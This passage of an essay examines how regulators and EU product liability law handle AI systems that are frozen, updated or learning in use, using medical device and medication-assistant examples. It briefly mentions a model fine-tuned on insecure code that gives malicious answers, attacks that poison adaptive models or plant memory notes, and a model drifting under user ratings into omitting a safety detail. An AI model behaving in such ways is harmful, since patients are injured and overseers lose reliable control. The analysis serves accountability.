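Suppose Beacon wants to retrain the model on recordings from older patients. The authorised version agrees with human experts on 85% of each recording, and the protocol requires at least 84% on recordings the model has never seen (these figures are invented). If the retrained version reaches 87%, Beacon can release it, document the change and update the instructions, but if it reaches only 83%, Beacon can't release it. Beacon also couldn't use the plan to start selling the program as a test for epilepsy, because changes under a plan have to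 stay within the device's intended use.

The FDA also recommends comparing every new version with the original device. This deals with the slow decline that Cursor could miss by comparing each version only with the one before. Similarly, Apple's plan for its irregular heart rhythm feature defines a "region of potential changes" to the algorithms and sets out tests that compare new versions with version 2.0.

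### What regulators gain from a fixed version

With a fixed version, FDA can test the same software that patients will get. FDA's authorisation letter gives the title and version number of the change plan. FDA also recommends that the manufacturer tell users what it has changed, for instance in a version history. After an accident, an investigator should be able to find out which version the hospital was running, what tests that version had passed and which company released it.

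Matthias argued that no manual can specify the behaviour of a machine that learns in use. A change plan is a kind of manual for the changes. It sets limits, proposed by the manufacturer, on how far the next version can differ from the original, though it doesn't specify what that version will do with a particular patient. A company that stays within its own plan can hardly claim that the change was outside its control.

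The same approach might work for an online learner. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates. The manufacturer would then be responsible for its choice of boundaries, even though nobody approved the individual updates.

This is good evidence that fixing a model gives its developer control, since a system of regulation depends on it. But few manufacturers use change plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Use may be growing, since Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 12 among 86 devices authorised between April and June 2026.

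Authorisation doesn't guarantee that the tests were good. Most AI devices reach the market because FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports on a study of 950 authorised devices, 60 of which had 182 recall events between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. The recalls reflect poorly on the testing, but they also show that someone could identify the faulty product and act on it, which is much harder when every copy has learned something different.

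The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has taken a narrower approach than the FDA. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that the developer trains beforehand and freezes by the time of approval, and left learning in service for later. If each aircraft's software learned from its own flights, an airline with 100 identical aircraft could soon have 100 different systems, and the original tests would no longer apply to any of them.

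### A fixed model in a changing hospital

A fixed model can become less accurate because the patients and data it receives no longer resemble those it learned from, a mismatch researchers call dataset shift. Hatherley (2025) gives several examples in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor area and bring a different pattern of disease. A celebrity may get a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to come in and ask about it.

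Nestor and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on older intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and tested them on later ones. After the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, one model's score for predicting deaths fell by 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The researchers then grouped the raw data into clinical concepts, so that blood pressure readings were treated as the same measurement whichever system had recorded them. With this change the score fell by only 0.06. Most of the loss had come from how the hospital labelled its data, which a careful developer could have prepared for.

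Even if a model and its error rates stay the same, the share of its positive reports that are wrong can change with the patients it tests. In the earlier example of Matthias's cancer classifier, about 21% of positive reports were wrong when 100 in every 1,000 patients had cancer. Suppose publicity then brings in many worried but healthy people, so that only 20 in every 1,000 have cancer. With the same error rates (99% of cancers caught, and false alarms for 3% of healthy patients), the program reports cancer in about 49 people out of 1,000, and about 29 of those reports, or 60%, are wrong. A doctor who still expects four out of five positive reports to be right will be badly mistaken, because only about two in five now are.

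Someone has to notice this. The hospital knows who its patients are, but the manufacturer may know only what hospitals report. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing debate over whether FDA needs more power to monitor AI devices after release, and Congress has told FDA to assess the question. A developer who freezes a model and then stops checking it still controls the weights but gradually loses track of how well the model works.

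### Change over time and differences between hospitals

One remedy for dataset shift is to let the model keep learning. Hatherley and Sparrow call the resulting change over time diachronic evolution. If each hospital's copy learned from that hospital's patients, the copies would also come to differ from one another, which they call synchronic variation.

When a program changes over time, a clinician's experience with it goes out of date, so a program she rightly trusted in March may deserve less trust in June. Even recent experience can mislead her if she works a shift at another hospital where the program's copy is different. A colleague's advice also becomes less useful unless the colleague uses the same copy.

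Regulators would have to check each hospital's copy separately, much as Cursor would if it tailored Composer to each customer. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that hospitals could instead use federated learning, which trains a shared model while each hospital's data stays where it is. This could keep the copies the same, but it requires expensive computing and standardised data. The shared model may also suit some hospitals' patients less well than a local one.

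Freezing is an easier way to keep copies of a program identical across hospitals. Their accuracy can still vary, because one hospital may have older patients or a different scanner. But a clinician who moves between hospitals that use the same frozen program can at least assume it will treat the same input the same way.

Learning in use also creates new risks. An attacker who feeds bad data to a locked model can affect individual results, but the same attack on an adaptive model could affect every later patient. Hatherley and Sparrow imagine clinicians choosing what data to enter to steer the system, much as people try to manage their Spotify recommendations. A clinician who did that would be helping to train the device, and would bear some responsibility if it learned the wrong thing.

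### Why an update can be hard to follow

Manufacturers can also deal with dataset shift by updating a fixed model periodically. Each update produces a new fixed version that someone can test. But clinicians have to get used to each new version, and Hatherley argues that they often can't tell what has changed. He calls this update opacity. It occurs when even an expert cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input.

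This is a separate problem from the unreadable weights that worried Matthias. Some tools are meant to explain a model's output, for instance by highlighting the part of a scan that influenced it most. At best, such a tool helps a doctor understand today's answer, but not why last month's version would have given a different one.

Doctors learn by experience when to rely on a program, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and software until the users adjusted. This can happen even when the new version is more accurate. Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

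C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right about 900 patients out of 1,000 and the new one about 920. If both are right about 855 of them, C is 855/900, or 95%. The update has corrected 65 errors and introduced 45 new ones. The new errors are particularly dangerous because doctors had learned, correctly, to trust the program in those cases.

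Developers could aim for high compatibility when they retrain. They could also issue an "update card" with each version that describes changes in its performance and limits. Hatherley doubts that such cards would be practical for a program that changes every other day, and they would add to what clinicians have to read.

He also considers whether this is a double standard, since human experts change their minds without announcing it and medical guidelines change often. He replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why her advice has changed, and that one program can affect millions of decisions. The second reply is more convincing than the first, which works less well for guidelines because a doctor can't easily question the committee that wrote them.

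### Disclosing the changes that matter

Telling clinicians about every update would overwhelm them, but if they hear nothing they will rely on an outdated picture of the program. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a threshold. The manufacturer regularly measures the things that matter for the system's job, such as accuracy and how it treats particular groups. A change that takes the system outside the limits of its original assessment, which they base on the EU's AI Act, requires a new assessment or some other intervention. For smaller changes, the manufacturer informs users when

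Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the list of measurements at release, m(tᵢ) is the list after update i, Δ is the distance between the two lists, and ε is the threshold. The simplest Δ adds up the differences.

Their example is a program that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer her to a specialist centre, or monitor her. After eight months the manufacturer retrains it because a scanner upgrade has changed the images. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the program now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients.

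In an invented example, the program's accuracy before the update is 0.90, its false-alarm rate is 0.10, and it recommends transfer for 0.30 of patients over 75. After the update, the figures are 0.91, 0.09 and 0.42. The absolute differences add up to 0.14, so under a rule with a threshold of 0.10, the manufacturer has to tell the doctors. If it had measured only accuracy and false alarms, the total would have been 0.02, and it would not have had to tell them. The rule therefore works only if the manufacturer measures what doctors would want to know about.

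Comparing every update only with the first version can also miss a sudden change. Suppose one update raises the transfer rate for over-75s from 0.30 to 0.38 and the next lowers it to 0.22, while everything else stays the same. Each version is only 0.08 from the original, so neither triggers a notice, even though a doctor used to the first update would see the rate fall by 0.16 overnight. Comparing with the original helps catch a slow decline, but the doctor also needs to know how each version differs from the previous one. The manufacturer could easily make both comparisons.

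Ferrario and Hatherley want the notice to appear inside the program, as a short banner about patients over 75 with more detail one tap away. This is not common practice. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the change plans that Dabek and colleagues examined included a way of notifying users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, which a doctor treating a stroke patient is not going to reread, and only 33% used notices in the program itself.

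### Can the clinician be responsible?

Ferrario and Hatherley continue the stroke example with an accident. Four days after the update, a registrar (a hospital doctor in specialist training) follows the program's advice to monitor a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The manufacturer can show that the program stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the program, but neither can show that the registrar knew the program now treated elderly patients differently.

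On Matthias's condition, it would be unfair to blame her for not allowing for a change she couldn't have known about. But this doesn't leave a responsibility gap, because people at the manufacturer knew about the update, decided what to tell the hospital, and could have checked how the update affected elderly patients. The hospital could have asked for that information before accepting the new version.

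A disclosure rule would require the manufacturer to tell the hospital about a change and the hospital to acknowledge the notice, and the registrar would see it while she worked. If the manufacturer judged a change too small to mention, there would be a record of that judgement that others could challenge. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because the manufacturer would have to defend its decision not to disclose a change.

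The banner could shift blame to the registrar without giving her much control. If she dismisses it while a patient is waiting, the hospital has a record that she saw it, but she can't switch back to the old version. Being told that recommendations for over-75s "may differ" doesn't help her judge whether this one is wrong. She needs a way to act on the warning, such as trying the new version on old cases beforehand or calling a stroke specialist about any patient in the affected group. If she has that option and ignores it, she shares the responsibility.

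A doctor doesn't have to understand every update to rely on the program reasonably. Doctors trust blood tests without knowing when the laboratory last changed its chemicals. Hatherley discusses a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in accepting a system's output if the system is reliable. He objects that a program can be more reliable than doctors across the population but less reliable for a particular group, so it may be unclear whether to follow the program or the doctor.

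That objection applies to the stroke case, where the average improved while the advice for elderly patients changed. The registrar can reasonably rely on the program if someone has tested the current version on patients like hers and told her it works. If nobody has, the hospital that gave her the program bears more responsibility than she does.

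## European product liability from 9 December 2026

In Europe, the stroke patient in that example could claim compensation from the program's manufacturer without showing that anybody was careless, provided she proved that the program was defective and that the defect harmed her. EU countries have had a rule like this for faulty products since the 1980s, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question for products released from 9 December 2026. Software is a product whether it runs on the owner's device or on its maker's computers, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

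### Learning as a feature of the product

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must weigh all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, learning is included because people can legitimately expect software makers to prevent dangerous behaviour, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

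Under this rule, the features that Matthias's elevator company has to answer for include the ability to change, which it offered as its excuse.

The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures people, but not if it only loses their money. The child hit by the galloping robot dog could claim. The healthy woman wrongly diagnosed with cancer could claim for her distress only if it amounted to a medically recognised condition. Scott Shambaugh's complaint about a hostile article would fall under other laws.

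### Control after release

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. A kettle maker shouldn't have to pay because somebody damaged the kettle a year later. But the manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from any of the following and the cause is within its control:

- software, including updates
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
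- a connected digital service the product needs in order to work
- a substantial modification of the product

"Manufacturer's control" covers changes the manufacturer makes, changes by others that it authorises or consents to, and the ability to supply updates. A company that can still update a product is therefore in control of it, even if it hasn't changed the product for a year. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous fault and didn't can't argue in its defence that the fault appeared late.

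Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Product safety rules define which modifications are substantial. If they contain no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product the modification didn't affect.

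One objection is that these rules encourage developers to give up control of their models. A company that hosts its model stays liable for later defects, whereas one that sells a copy it can never update may be able to argue that the defect arose after the sale. This incentive is real but limited. If the copy learns something dangerous on an offline computer, the injured person can argue that the product was defective from the start because it was able to learn it. If the copy is frozen, the seller can't use this defence for a fault that was already in the weights.

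### Proving a defect nobody can see

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Proving this against the maker of a neural network would often be hopeless, so the European Union made it easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

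A further presumption covers cases that are excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity, and the preamble lists machine learning as a source of it. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. If the evidence made a defect 60% likely (the directive gives no percentage), she would lose in a country whose courts normally require near certainty. With the presumption she could win, unless the company showed that there was no defect.

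One defence still depends on what could have been known, which was Matthias's concern. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at release or while it controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so what the company's own staff knew doesn't matter. This defence would probably have failed for a fault like Mythos 5's, because a handful of simulated runs could have revealed it.

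The first firm to fine-tune a model on insecure code would have a better argument that the defect was undiscoverable. Fifty unrelated questions would have exposed the malicious answers, but no one had a reason to ask them. The directive leaves open whether a defect is discoverable when a method for finding it exists but no one has thought to look. A company that hosts its product also can't rely for long on what researchers knew at launch, because it still controls the product as they learn more.

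Countries can depart from this defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it altogether. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients used as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Which products, and in which countries

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old ones still govern earlier products. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products released on the ninth under neither directive. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

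A directive sets out what each country's law must contain, but a private claimant usually can't rely on it directly against a company. Many countries are late in passing their laws, so a patient in one of them may have to sue under the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. In about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry had produced a draft, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

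### One wrong dose, four set-ups

Suppose that in 2027, in a country that has adopted the new rules, a company releases an assistant to help patients with their medicines. A woman who takes methotrexate for arthritis asks it how often to take her tablets. Its answer is to take them daily, and she spends three weeks in hospital after following it. Patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them.

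| Set-up | Who is probably liable | Provision that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted frozen model | The company selling the assistant | Article 7, on what counts as defective |
| Frozen model with memory | The company selling the assistant and its memory | Article 7(2)(c), on the ability to keep learning |
| Model fine-tuned by a hospital supplier | The supplier, perhaps with the original developer | Article 8, on manufacturers and modifiers |
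| Model retrained from use | The company that retrains it | Article 11(2), on software within its control |

In all four, the company could argue that it only gave her information, which the preamble excludes from the meaning of "product". It could cite *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), a precedent from the old rules. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

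The patient can reply that a newspaper only carries text somebody wrote, whereas the assistant's software produced this advice when she used it. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument seems better, especially for a product sold to answer questions about medicines, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

**A hosted frozen model.** If the model has been prone to this mistake since release, the company can't argue that the defect arose later. It is harder to decide whether one wrong answer makes the assistant defective. Suppose an expert reruns her question 1,000 times and gets the dangerous answer twice. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, and pharmacists make mistakes too. But if patients ask five million such questions a year, that 0.2% error rate means 10,000 dangerous answers, and a court could well decide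 that the public is entitled to expect fewer.

Telling users to check with their doctor wouldn't protect the company from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker of a general chatbot would have a stronger defence, since people expect less of it on medical matters, although they will predictably ask it about their medication.

Freezing could also help the next patient. The preamble lets a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That passage concerns products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining devices, so a court might not extend it to an assistant. If one did, copies with identical weights would be much easier to compare than copies that had each learned something different.

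**A frozen model with memory.** Suppose the assistant had saved a note about another drug, "takes tablets every morning", and later applied it to methotrexate. The directive refers to a product's ability to learn and doesn't require the learning to happen in the weights, so a store of notes probably counts. Otherwise, a company could avoid the provision by keeping what its product learns in a text file. It is unclear whether a court would treat the note as part of the software or as information from the patient.

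The court may reduce her compensation if the note records her own careless statement to the assistant that she took all her tablets daily. If a stranger planted the note through a security hole that made the product defective, she can still claim the full amount from the company. If another firm supplied the model, that firm can argue that the fault lay in the design of the assistant built around the model, not in the model itself.

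A hospital supplier that fine-tunes a general model on hospital records and sells the result under its own name is a manufacturer for that reason alone. It also counts as one if it substantially modified the model outside the developer's control. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it changes the model's purpose and danger, so even a tiny fine-tune can qualify, unlike under the AI Act's one-third compute rule for general-purpose models.

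A supplier that claims to be only a modifier might argue that the defect was in a part of the model it hadn't changed. This would be hard to prove, because narrow training can affect unrelated answers, as it did in the insecure-code experiment.

The original developer's liability is less clear. If the supplier used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer arguably consented to the modification, which would keep the model within its control. The patient could then recover full compensation from either company, and the companies would have to settle their shares between themselves. If the supplier downloaded the weights, the directive may not cover the developer, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether a large company's free release of weights is non-commercial, and whether weights without the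 training data and code count as open source.

The hospital might also be liable, but usually for negligence under national law. The directive's rules apply mainly to those who make and supply products.

**A model retrained from use.** Suppose patients gave higher ratings to shorter answers, and after several rounds of retraining the model stopped adding "once a week". This case is the closest to Matthias's elevator, and probably the easiest in which to hold the company liable. The preamble expressly includes defects that arise after release because of machine-learning algorithms within the manufacturer's control. The company also can't blame its users for the ratings, since another person's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what it owes the patient.

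The claimant would have difficulty finding the version of the model that answered her. A company has to disclose evidence at its disposal, but it may no longer have a version it deleted months ago. She would then need other evidence that a defect was likely, such as complaints from the week she got the answer.

Retraining may also change which law applies. If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the preamble treats the result as a product released at the time of the change. An assistant launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules because of what it learned in 2027, while one its maker had left unchanged would stay under the old rules.

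### Planned and unplanned learning in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they hurt anyone, and it treats learning after release as something a company can plan for. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the preamble explains as an ability to change by learning while in use. The word "may" means the definition also covers frozen models.

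Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose a hospital program selects patients to test for a disease that affects 10% of people in each of two districts, and each district has 1,000 people. The program sends 500 people from the first district for tests and 100 from the second, so doctors find about 50 cases in the first and 10 in the second. If the program learns from these results and counts untested people as healthy, it will estimate the second district's risk at a fifth of the first's, and may send even fewer people from there next time.

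Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. American change plans for medical devices are similar. The provider of the hospital program could specify two limits between which the program may adjust its testing threshold. A change outside those limits would require a new assessment if it affected the program's compliance with the Act. Article 43 doesn't settle whether a frozen model "continues to learn" when it writes to a memory, which matters for most of today's agents.

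If a planned change injured someone and the manufacturer's software had made the product defective, the manufacturer would remain liable under the product liability rules, whether or not an assessor had seen the plan.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The amending law of July 2026 delayed a core part of the AI Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The 2028 date would ordinarily apply to a dosing assistant that counts as a medical device.

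The delay slightly weakens the patient's position. She can ask a court to presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, but the company can't breach its duties under the AI Act until they apply. She can still rely on existing rules for medical devices.

### Who pays and who is to blame

Matthias's objection that responsibility without control is unjust largely doesn't apply to compensation under the directive. The preamble justifies liability without fault as a fair way to divide the risks of modern technology, which doesn't depend on whether anyone knew about a particular patient. The company chose to sell the assistant, earns money from it, and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. Marino and Tamburrini had much the same solution in mind.

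A court can find that a product was defective without finding that anybody behaved badly. Suppose one company tested its assistant on 100,000 questions about medicines, another tested its assistant on none, and both assistants gave the same fatal advice. Both companies could owe the same compensation, even though a grieving family would have good reason to resent the people at the second company and perhaps no reason to resent those at the first.

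The rules on evidence help a little with this. A court hearing a product liability claim can order a company to produce its tests and explain them clearly, which the public could not do after Tay and GPT-4o. Having to give such an explanation is part of what Johnson means by accountability. The company can still avoid much of this disclosure by settling early, and a claimant who doesn't have to prove fault may never ask who ignored a warning.

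The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while centre-right members think the AI Act is enough, according to Stanciuc. For now, fault-based claims depend mainly on national law.

"Control" also has a weaker meaning in the directive than in Matthias's paper. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be in control just because it is able to send an update, even if nobody there knows that the assistant is confusing weekly and daily doses. That is enough to make the company pay, but not to make anyone there blameworthy. If a pharmacist then reports the mistake, staff who read her message and leave the assistant running have the knowledge and the choice that Matthias required, whether the model learned the mistake last week or had it from the start.
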